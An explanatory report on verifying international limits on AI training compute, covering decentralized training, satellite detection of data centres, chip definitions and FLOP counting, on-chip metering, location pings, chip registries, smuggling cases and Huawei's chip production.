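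Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examined a much bigger case, a ten-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Dedicated fibre would connect the sites in a ring 4,800 kilometres long, and they would exchange full gradients at every step, without low-communication methods. Each batch would take nearly five seconds to process. Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring through fibre, and with enough cables the complete exchange would take under a quarter of a second. A 100-day run would therefore last at most five days longer than on a single site, and the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres.

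Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus when they can get enough power for one, because linked sites are harder to run and need permits in several places. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) reported that operators had begun moving towards linked sites, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell were developing networks to connect them.

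Spreading a run across sites this way doesn't hide it. The smallest site in Epoch AI's example would draw 300 megawatts, and its share of the run would be about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, enough alone to exceed the threshold of every proposed ban. With smaller runs, though, inspectors who treated each site as a separate cluster could miss a violation, so a rule has to count linked sites together. Ansari notes that classifiers become less accurate when a run is spread over several cloud providers. A 2026 MIRI analysis found that a treaty needs more than speed to define which clusters must be registered, and proposed adding a memory criterion.

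### How small a facility can a satellite find?

Inspectors can look for an undeclared facility's buildings, power use and cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot a data centre above about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents), and that detection gets much harder below that size.

Koopmanschap and Barten base the figure on an open-source classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten then checked whether there was a physical reason for this difference. A facility with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, usually through large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, which are only economical above 5 to 10 megawatts. Such a facility could fit into a building of about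 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on a building that small stands out. Smaller facilities can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a hotel.

Electricity records are of limited help in finding large training runs. A utility can easily see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power around the clock. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts. At 100 kilowatts, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, along with millions of ordinary businesses that use similar amounts of electricity.

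The 10-megawatt figure comes from one analysis with a small sample. Koopmanschap and Barten say it shows that facilities of that size can be detected, but does not establish the smallest detectable size. Intelligence agencies may do better, since they have images and informants that public researchers lack. But the classifier's results come from facilities that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think inspectors could rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

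Whether detecting facilities at 10 megawatts is enough depends on the limit on training compute. A facility with 10,000 H100s runs at the maximum speed Miotti's draft allows for a cluster, so it would take years to reach the amount of training compute that draft bans, and other states would have time to find it by other means. At full speed, the same chips would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day. Enforcing a low limit requires a way to find much smaller facilities or to stop chips from reaching them.

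### Which part of verification fails first?

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the verifier's task into three problems: keeping monitored chips compliant, controlling new chips, and finding hidden capacity. They ask how each problem changes as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model.

Keeping monitored chips compliant gets more expensive because more facilities can break the rules, but it remains possible. Inspectors monitor each chip individually, so whether a check works doesn't depend on how many chips a violation takes. If the checks fail, the authorities can still cut the power.

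Controlling new chips also stays feasible, because inspectors can still track each one from the factory. Stealing chips in transit would become more worthwhile if a violation needed fewer of them. Secret factories could eventually become a problem too, since a state might manage with simpler chips that are easier to make. But a chip factory would still be bigger and easier to find than the data centre that used its chips.

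Hidden capacity is harder to find in smaller facilities because they leave less evidence. A smaller facility needs less power and cooling, employs fewer people who might talk, leaves fewer sales records and building permits, and could fit in more buildings. A catalogue of the largest data centres, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, covers only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although its compilers weren't looking for small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden capacity to be the first part of verification to fail.

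They don't recommend putting most research effort into it, since progress on the other two problems may be easier. Sending every new accelerator to a monitored site would also narrow the search to chips made before the agreement, which will slowly wear out and become outdated. An early agreement would leave fewer of these chips to find.

Low-communication training makes large runs harder to find, because the groups of chips in one run no longer have to be near each other. Epoch AI warned that training over the internet limits the scale of models that regulators can control by finding large data centres.

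### Do inspectors have to find the buildings?

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that AI compute is just distributed computing. If he is right, there is no separate AI infrastructure for inspectors to watch, and a rule on AI compute would have to cover computing in general. Training over the internet seems to support him because it uses the same networks and online storage as everything else.

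Chips can be tracked without finding the buildings that house them. A chip registry would list an accelerator whether it ended up in a giant campus or a rented office, and an owner who could not produce it would have to explain why. Training over slower links doesn't weaken this check. Covenant-72B and INTELLECT-1 were trained without a large data centre, but both ran on Nvidia data-centre accelerators, which such a registry would list.

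The reply does not cover accelerators sold before the registry existed, some of which have no known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, for which Mueller's argument is stronger. The company Pluralis splits a model's layers between participants so that smaller machines can help. Brukhman reports that in June 2026 it trained a model with eight billion weights on thousands of GPUs of different kinds. That model is a ninth the size of Covenant-72B.

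## What do the schemes assume about the chips themselves?

Chip registries in verification schemes generally list specialised AI accelerators, leave out the chips in personal computers, and count the accelerators in H100-equivalents. This works as long as the two kinds of chip are easy to tell apart and everyone measures a chip's speed the same way.

### How do rules define an AI chip?

US officials have changed the definition of a restricted chip in their export controls several times. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of fast chips that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. Nvidia slowed the links on its accelerators to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

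A year later, in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the department rewrote the definition, which has the code 3A090. It dropped the test of link speed and relied on a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

If a chip can work with several sizes of number, its TPP is the highest result across those sizes. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 (990 × 16). The controls apply to any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and to some slower chips whose TPP is high for their silicon area.

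Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a TPP below 2,400 but faster memory than the H100. Memory speed often limits inference, so the H20 was good at running trained models. The government began requiring a licence to export it in April 2025. In January 2026 the department agreed to consider, case by case, sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

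Each of Nvidia's designs fell short on the measure officials had chosen but stayed strong on the others. A treaty can avoid much of this problem by limiting the total speed of a cluster, as MIRI's draft does, because a violator then gains nothing by using a larger number of slower chips. Exporters already do a similar calculation on licence applications, where they must add up the TPP of all the chips in each item, according to a copy of the rules on the customs site CustomsMobile.

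### Why do the schemes leave out gaming cards?

Gaming cards can be fairly fast. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,300, a third of the H100's, and went on sale for about a twentieth of the H100's price. It was fast enough to fall under the US export controls, so Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China.

The bigger differences are in link speed and memory. In 2023, Shavit compared links of 900 and 64 gigabytes a second, a fourteenfold gap. Both speeds have since doubled, to 1,800 on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators and 128 on the RTX 5090, so the gap is the same. The newer Rubin accelerators reach 3,600, which widens the gap to 28-fold. The RTX 5090 also has 32 gigabytes of memory, compared with 288 on the largest Blackwell and Rubin chips.

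Shavit says developers also prefer accelerators because they use less energy for the same work and because licence terms often forbid companies from putting consumer cards in data centres. Neither reason would stop someone who was already breaking a treaty. Low-communication training also makes slow links less of a barrier, but only for links between copies of a model.

The exemption for personal computers is partly a moral choice. Shavit considers it unacceptable for governments to police what people do on their own machines. Scher and colleagues agree, and also doubt that such policing is possible. They warn that if algorithms keep improving, ordinary computers will eventually be able to train dangerous models, which is one of their reasons for restricting research.

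One RTX 4090 running at full speed for a year does about 10^22 FLOP. By this rough estimate, training a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would come within the card's reach in about four years if the compute required fell sixfold a year, and in a little over six years if it fell threefold. The card's small memory would remain a serious obstacle.

Ordinary processors (CPUs) are even less suited to the dense matrix arithmetic of current models. SLIDE, a program from 2019, partly avoids this problem by predicting which units of a network will respond to an input and computing only those. On a 44-core CPU it trained a network 3.5 times as fast as an Nvidia V100 accelerator did. But the method needs networks in which few units respond to any one input, and it has not become a standard way of training large models.

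### How much work is one FLOP?

A chip can multiply short numbers faster than long ones because the circuits are smaller and less data has to move. Developers used to train mostly with 16-bit numbers, but they have moved towards 8 bits and are starting to use 4. They usually keep a more precise copy of the weights so that rounding errors don't build up. DeepSeek did most of V3's training arithmetic in 8 bits. In 2025 Nvidia's researchers pretrained a model of 12 billion weights in 4 bits, and it scored about as well as the same model trained in 8.

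The same chip therefore has several speeds. The table gives peak speeds in units of 10^15 FLOP/s.

| Nvidia chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 2 | No 4-bit mode |
| Blackwell | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2.5 | 5 | 15 |

Nvidia often advertises figures twice as high because it assumes the chip can skip half of the multiplications when many of the numbers are zero.

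Suppose a developer trains a model in 8-bit arithmetic on 3,000 H100s for 60 days, at half their peak speed. Counting every operation, the run takes

3,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.5 × 5.2 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP

An inspector who knows only the number of chips, the time and the usual H100 rating of 10^15 FLOP/s would calculate 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The first figure is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the second is below it, although both describe the same run.

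The EU AI Act counts floating-point operations and California's SB 53 counts both integer and floating-point operations, but neither specifies how many bits an operation must use, so the laws don't settle which figure is right. Counting every operation equally seems better for judging a model, because an 8-bit operation contributes almost as much to training as a 16-bit one. Multiplying by the number of bits, as TPP does, works better for comparing hardware. It would give the example run the same total whether the inspector used the 8-bit or the 16-bit speed.

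Treaties that count chips in H100-equivalents must also choose how to measure them. A Blackwell Ultra chip is worth 2.5 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic and 3.8 by total processing performance (TPP). It is worth 7.5 if developers train in 4 bits on the Blackwell Ultra and 8 bits on the H100. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents would therefore allow six, four or two of these chips, depending on the measure.

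Training with shorter numbers also means more inspections. Shavit based his figure of 77,000 inspections a year on the H100's 16-bit speed. If violators train in 8 bits, each chip does twice as many operations a day, a run needs half as many chips, and the number of inspections doubles to about 154,000.

### Chips built for inference

Some new chips do the same arithmetic as an H100 in a different layout. Groq's first inference chip keeps a model's weights in 230 megabytes of very fast on-chip memory, so holding one large model takes hundreds of chips. By Chaubard and colleagues' memory estimates for OPT-30B, about 260 of these chips could run the model, but training it with backpropagation would take about 2,600. The chip is therefore a poor choice for training large models, though training with evolution strategies would need little more memory than inference does.

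FLOP limits apply unchanged to inference chips. Groq's inference chip does about 750 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance of 6,000, above the US cutoff. A registry that listed only chips sold for training would omit it.

### Wafer-scale chips

Chipmakers normally cut a silicon wafer into dozens of chips. Cerebras leaves it almost whole, and its WSE-3 processor is about the size of a dinner plate. The company rates it at 1.25 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 125 times an H100's 16-bit speed. Cerebras trained a family of language models with up to 13 billion weights on an earlier version of the chip.

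Wafer-scale chips do ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so FLOP limits apply to them. But inspectors who counted chips without considering their speed would badly underestimate their computing power, since one WSE-3 is well above the 16 H100-equivalents that MIRI's draft would allow outside monitored sites. A definition based on links between chips would also work poorly, because most of the traffic stays on the wafer.

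Shavit's weight snapshots rely on each chip holding its share of the weights in memory. When Cerebras trains a large model, the weights instead stay in a separate memory unit, which sends them to the wafer one layer at a time and updates them when the gradients come back. The verifier would have to take snapshots from that unit.

### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain by keeping memory and computation close together. Many of them run spiking networks, whose units compute only when a spike arrives. Kashif and colleagues argue that compute thresholds are "inapplicable" to such systems, because the thresholds are measured in clocked floating-point operations, while these chips respond to events.

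Their main evidence is IBM's NorthPole chip. A server with 16 NorthPole cards ran a language model with three billion weights at 28,356 tokens a second. Each card used 42 watts and produced about 73 times as many tokens per unit of energy as an H100. Kashif and colleagues also estimate that event-driven chips need about a hundredth as many operations for similar accuracy.

NorthPole is weak evidence for the claim about FLOP. Its design takes ideas from the brain, but it runs ordinary neural networks, using 4-bit integers in this test. By the usual rule of two operations per weight per token, the server did about 1.7 × 10^14 operations a second. An inspector could count this work as easily as an H100's if the legal definition of compute included integer operations. SB 53 counts them, but the EU's definition, read literally, does not.

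The comparison with the H100 also overstates NorthPole's advantage. The H100 handled one request at a time to minimize delay, so it produced only 406 tokens a second, about 0.25% of its peak speed. An H100 serving many users at once uses far less energy per token. IBM built NorthPole for inference, so the result is not evidence about training.

Chips that actually compute with spikes are a better test. Intel's largest system, Hala Point, links 1,152 of its Loihi 2 chips and can process about 380 trillion signals between units per second. That is 1.2 × 10^22 signals a year, just above the level at which MIRI's draft would start monitoring. If each signal did as much as a hundred ordinary operations, as the estimate by Kashif and colleagues suggests, a year's total would equal about 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the draft's ban starts. That would be a reason to set a separate limit for spiking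 chips, but their computation could still be counted.

Researchers have so far used spiking chips for much smaller tasks. Kashif and colleagues cite a result in which a Loihi 2 chip recognised handwritten digits with several thousand times less energy than a GPU. The same researchers ran backpropagation on the chip, so training on spiking hardware is possible, but only on a tiny scale. Companies still make these chips in small batches, and Kashif and colleagues report that scaling them up remains difficult.

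Their stronger objection concerns chips that keep learning while in use, which have no final set of weights for an inspector to examine. They suggest a simple measure for this case:

weight-change ratio = weights changed in a period / total weights

Many neuromorphic chips can raise a flag whenever a weight changes. A low, steady rate of flags would suggest that the model is nearly fixed, and a sudden rise would suggest that it is learning. This check would work with any training method, but a verifier would have to trust the chip's flags.

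### Analogue and optical chips

An analogue chip stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. When the chip applies voltages to a grid of cells, the currents add up to the result of a matrix multiplication, so there are no separate multiplications to count. In 2023 IBM ran a speech-recognition model with 45 million weights across five such chips. Training on these chips is much harder than inference, because it needs many small, precise changes to the weights and the cells are noisy.

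Optical chips do similar arithmetic with light. Lightmatter described one in 2025 that ran small language and image models at about 65 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a fifteenth of the H100's speed. Nobody appears to have trained a large model on either kind of chip. A FLOP limit would need a conversion rule to cover these chips, such as counting the multiplications a digital chip would need for the same result. For now, optics may affect verification more by linking ordinary chips over longer distances, because inspectors look for large clusters in one place.

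### Can a chip count its own work?

The most direct way to enforce a FLOP limit would be a meter inside each chip. Ansari describes three designs.

The cheapest of the schemes would use counters that chips already have. The H100 can record its FLOP, memory use, power and traffic. But Nvidia built these counters to find faults, and owners can reach them through the chip's firmware, so a determined owner could probably falsify the readings.

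A design by James Petrie would scatter about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, taking up about half a per cent of an H100's transistors. Each block would hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance ran out, the block would stop essential circuits unless the owner had a new licence. The blocks would have no protective casing, but an attacker would have to defeat many of them.

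In the third design, a separate processor inside a tamper-proof case would watch every instruction and all data going to and from the AI chip. One case is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but an attacker would have to break into only that one. Nobody has published how much this processor would slow the chip down. In any of these designs, the meter would also have to record the number format, or its total would be as ambiguous as the one in the example above.

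None of the three exists as a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that metered chips would take another four years to spread widely enough. If companies started now, metered chips would become common sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If algorithmic efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 5 × 10^21 by mid-2032. That is below the level at which MIRI's draft would begin monitoring, though nobody knows whether efficiency will keep improving that fast.

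### What about chips already sold?

Shavit's weight snapshots need less new hardware than a meter would, but a chip must still prove which firmware it is running, block a return to older versions, and sign its records. If a chip lacks any of these features, Shavit suggests permanently attaching it to an ordinary processor that has the missing ones.

In 2021 Nvidia used firmware to slow down cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards, but miners found ways around the limit and had removed it completely by 2022. Scher and colleagues point out that owners can also refuse a firmware update, or wait to install it until shortly before an inspection. This is one reason they propose that inspectors find existing chips and bring them to monitored sites.

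Shavit estimated in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary features, and that these chips set a lower limit on the size of training run his scheme could detect. He expected them to matter less as newer chips got faster. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Their argument seems stronger, because an old H100 keeps its speed when faster chips come out, and better algorithms let its owner train a more capable model on it.

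The stock is also much larger now, at about 20 million frontier AI chips. If one per cent of them stayed outside the scheme and each was as fast as an H100, they could do about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in a month. A single violator would be unlikely to control them all, but a fiftieth of them could still exceed the EU's threshold in a month.

### Location checks in US law

Checking where a chip is takes much less engineering than metering what it does. The main method is a ping. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

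distance ≤ speed of light × delay / 2

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it cannot be in mainland China. A cheater can delay the reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that satellite navigation would work badly because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to penetrate data centre walls.

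Chips already in use could get location verification. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that Nvidia would only have to issue a firmware update, because the chips already have the communication hardware. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) finds the cost feasible but "non-trivial", warns of significant shortcomings, and recommends pings mainly as a source of leads for physical inspections.

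One weakness is that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key and use another machine to answer from the approved location. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead of a key. Their method re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests.

The US may soon require security mechanisms on some exported chips. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require them on chips classed as 3A090 or 4A090, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. On 3 December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but as of 5 December this year's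 is not yet law.

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. The software estimates a chip's location partly from signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 GPUs so far, about half a per cent of the world's frontier AI chips.

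The Act may not lead to pings at all. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which would also accept periodic audits at the buyer's site as a security mechanism. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and have up to a year to impose it. Rehman objects that owners could move chips before an audit if they knew when it was coming. Eastland reports that the bill has changed little since March.

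The Act would not lead to metering either. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page supporting the bill, quotes a clause that bars reading the Act as requiring a kill switch or anything else that hinders how a chip works. The requirement also covers only chips sent abroad, whereas a treaty would need to cover those in American data centres too. A ping precise enough to show that a chip is outside China cannot show whether it is in a monitored data centre or in a warehouse across town.

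## Will the chip supply stay concentrated enough to count?

A meter or a location check only works on a chip that the verifier knows exists. Treaty designers expect that inspectors could record each new chip at the factory, because few companies can make them. The plan works only if production stays with a few companies and someone tracks the chips after they are sold.

### From lithography machine to data centre

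An accelerator begins as a disc of silicon called a wafer. Lithography machines print circuit patterns on the wafer with light, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to make almost all of the world's advanced logic chips, which do the arithmetic. According to Ansari, only Samsung and Intel competed with TSMC in making these chips as of 2023.

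The factory cuts each wafer into pieces called dies. Three other companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies and supplies data fast enough to keep the logic dies busy. TSMC then mounts the logic and the memory on a slab of silicon with very dense wiring, in a packaging process called CoWoS. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator, for example, combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of memory. Koopmanschap and Barten know of no alternative to TSMC's packaging at a comparable scale or yield (the share of products that work).

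The bottlenecks end there. Assemblers build the accelerators into servers and sell them to cloud companies, resellers and governments, which can install them anywhere or rent them to others.

### What could a registry count?

A registry could simply list finished accelerators. It would be harder to cheat if it also counted the parts, because every accelerator uses up dies and memory that somebody else had to make. Ansari compares this to the accounting that nuclear inspectors do for uranium and plutonium. Two limits apply at once:

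accelerators ≤ wafers × dies per wafer × yield / logic dies per accelerator

accelerators ≤ memory stacks / stacks per accelerator

Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers with 60 logic dies on each, for an accelerator that, like Blackwell, uses two logic dies and eight memory stacks. If the factory reports a yield of 70% but achieves 80%, its records would show enough dies for 210,000 accelerators when it had made enough for 240,000. The 30,000 unreported accelerators would still need 240,000 memory stacks from other companies, so inspectors could notice the gap by comparing the suppliers' records. Some parts also fail during packaging, which would give a dishonest factory another excuse for the gap.

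Once an accelerator works, the registry would give it a serial number and record every later owner and site. Koopmanschap and Barten propose refusing transfers outside the monitored system by default and halting production at any factory that inspectors could not track. As a last resort, governments could stop production of new chips everywhere. Ansari considers a registry a near-term project that needs engineering but no fundamental research. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features below 14 nanometres, but that is still many more than the few that make frontier accelerators.

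The table sets each step beside China's position, as Epoch AI describes it in a report on Huawei.

| Step | Main suppliers | What a registry could record | China's position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | Every machine and its location | No EUV machines of its own, and probably none before 2030 |
| Advanced logic | TSMC, then Samsung and Intel | Wafers started and working dies | SMIC, with half of TSMC's transistor density |
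| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Stacks made and who bought them | CXMT and the smaller XMC, both just starting |
| Packaging | TSMC | Finished accelerators, by serial number | A relative strength, with several large companies |
| Servers and data centres | Many companies | Owner and site of each accelerator | Many companies |

### How much of the existing stock can anyone trace?

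Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, 15.7 million of which Epoch AI could tie to an owning company. The figures are actually in H100-equivalents, so inspectors would be looking for a different number of physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents.

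Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies that Epoch AI did not list individually, and 3.36 million belong to "other" owners. According to its changelog, Epoch AI later found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips in the "other" group as well, which inflated that group by around 1 million. If Koopmanschap and Barten used the uncorrected data, the "other" group is closer to 2.4 million.

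Most of these chips are not hidden. The "other" owners include small cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, along with national laboratories, businesses that run their own servers, and projects backed by foreign governments. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest possible hidden cluster. A million H100s at full speed would reach 10^27 FLOP, the highest ban threshold in any of the treaty drafts, in about 12 days, though one owner is very unlikely to have them all.

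The figure of 15.7 million with known owners is also less certain than it sounds. Epoch AI divides up total sales using company accounts and analysts' estimates, so it can't match any particular chip to an owner. According to its notes, it doesn't track which country the chips are in, and it may count a sale as complete when the chips reach a server assembler. Researchers have located only about 15% of the stock at specific sites.

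The stock has also grown since the ownership figures were compiled, which run to about the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship another 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and Google's chips added 2 million in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. These additions will more than double the world's total in a year, to at least 43 million. By Shavit's formula, catching the training run in his example would now take about 330,000 chip inspections a year instead of 77,000. There is no equally recent estimate of how much of the new stock has a known owner.

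### Where do the chips go after the sale?

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Nvidia had long denied that its most advanced chips were reaching China this way, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang described the supply chain as "complicated and vast", with "sources of leakages" on the way to customers (Los Angeles Times, *'I need to be more careful'*, 2026), and attributed the problem to "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

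Senators asked mostly about Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore. Nvidia put it on a no-sell list in June 2025, after some attempts to inspect shipments were blocked. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Justice Department is still investigating. Whatever it finds, the case shows how little a seller can do after delivery. Nvidia could refuse to sell Megaspeed more chips, but that didn't help Nvidia locate the earlier ones.

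Huang gave no figure for the amount of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up the cases in indictments and investigative reporting and gets nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Because many cases go undetected, its central estimate is 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of the AI compute in China and 3% of the world's at the time.

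Customs records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but this gap is unusually large. Adding the central smuggling estimate to China's legal purchases gives about 9% of the world's compute, close to the 10% or so in a separate Epoch AI estimate based on customs and production data.

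The smuggling shows that concentrated production is no substitute for tracking, since nearly every smuggled chip came from the same few factories. It isn't evidence that a registry would fail, because no registry existed at the time. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the US think tank CNAS, drafts a rule close to a registry, which would require companies to notify the government about AI chips.

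According to Epoch AI, Huawei evaded US export controls in 2024 by using a shell company to deceive TSMC into supplying about $500 million of wafers. A later teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. A registry would therefore have to check who ordered each wafer as well as who bought each finished chip.

Some evasion doesn't involve moving chips. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Tim Scott's complaint that Chinese developers were using advanced chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A registry that listed only the owner and site of those chips would show nothing wrong.

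### How much can China make for itself?

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower than Nvidia's. Its best, the Ascend 950DT, does 8-bit arithmetic at half the speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's 2026 output comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's.

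Memory is the main constraint on Huawei's production. Only about 240,000 of its 1.5 million accelerators will use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 will use ordinary memory with less bandwidth, and the remaining 510,000 will depend on foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled in. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei might make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

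Chinese factories also struggle to make large logic dies. The US blocks sales of EUV machines to China, so SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker, prints fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times on older machines. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia is using for its new Rubin chips.

Larger dies are more likely to contain a flaw. If flaws are spread evenly over the wafer, the yield Y of a die with area A is

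Y = e^(−DA)

where D is the number of flaws per unit of area. Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for one of Huawei's phone chips, which measures 137 square millimetres, and works out that the same flaw rate would give 12% for an 800-square-millimetre die. By the same formula, a 400-square-millimetre die, the size in the Ascend 950, would have a yield of about 35%. These figures start from an assumption, not a measurement at SMIC. They do help explain why Huawei chose two 400-square-millimetre dies for the Ascend 950 when the older 910C had two of about 665.

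Based on Epoch AI's report, Huawei seems unlikely to compete with Nvidia until at least 2030. A verifier would still have to worry about Huawei's chips, because treaty limits are absolute amounts of compute. If 1% of Huawei's output this year went missing, those chips running at full speed could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a day and a half. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would still be small next to Nvidia's output, but close to the total sold worldwide up to the end of 2025.

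Whether this growth makes a registry unworkable depends mostly on whether China joins the agreement. If it joined, the registry would have to add only a few companies (SMIC, CXMT and XMC), and inspectors could count their wafers and memory as they would count TSMC's. If China stayed out, ASML and TSMC could refuse to supply it, but they couldn't stop it from making chips without them.

### Could new factories or simpler designs spread production?

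New factories don't necessarily make the chip supply less concentrated. TSMC makes advanced chips in Arizona as well as in Taiwan, so inspectors have another site to visit but are still checking one company's records. The three big memory makers will spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new plants by 2030, according to Epoch AI, but this also adds sites without adding companies. Even a new competitor to TSMC would probably buy its EUV machines from ASML.

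Simpler designs are a bigger threat, since they can avoid a bottleneck altogether. Half of the accelerators Huawei makes this year don't need HBM, and neither does Groq's first inference chip, so counting memory stacks would miss them. Huawei also makes up for weak chips by linking many of them, and plans to ship a system of 8,192 chips this year. From 2030 it intends to stack layers of logic in its accelerators, which could keep older manufacturing processes competitive for longer. China can still import most of the tools for stacking two layers, although export controls cover some of those it would need for three or more.

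So far these designs are hard to use for the largest training runs. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software may improve as more Chinese developers use it.

### Is the window closing?

Ansari argues that governments have limited time to introduce hardware-based verification. As long as a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, a few governments can require those companies to register every chip and build in meters or locks. If production spreads, they lose that power. Metered chips may not be common until 2032 to 2034, and by then it could be too late. Ansari adds that China is investing in its own chips to end its dependence on foreign ones, and cites a game-theory study in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up a rival's innovation. Export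 controls, which keep production concentrated, might therefore help to spread it if they are very strict.

Ansari's sources disagree about China's progress in chipmaking. One describes recent Chinese chips as approaching the performance of Western ones, while another puts an independent industry "years if not decades away". Epoch AI's 2026 figures are closer to the second view.

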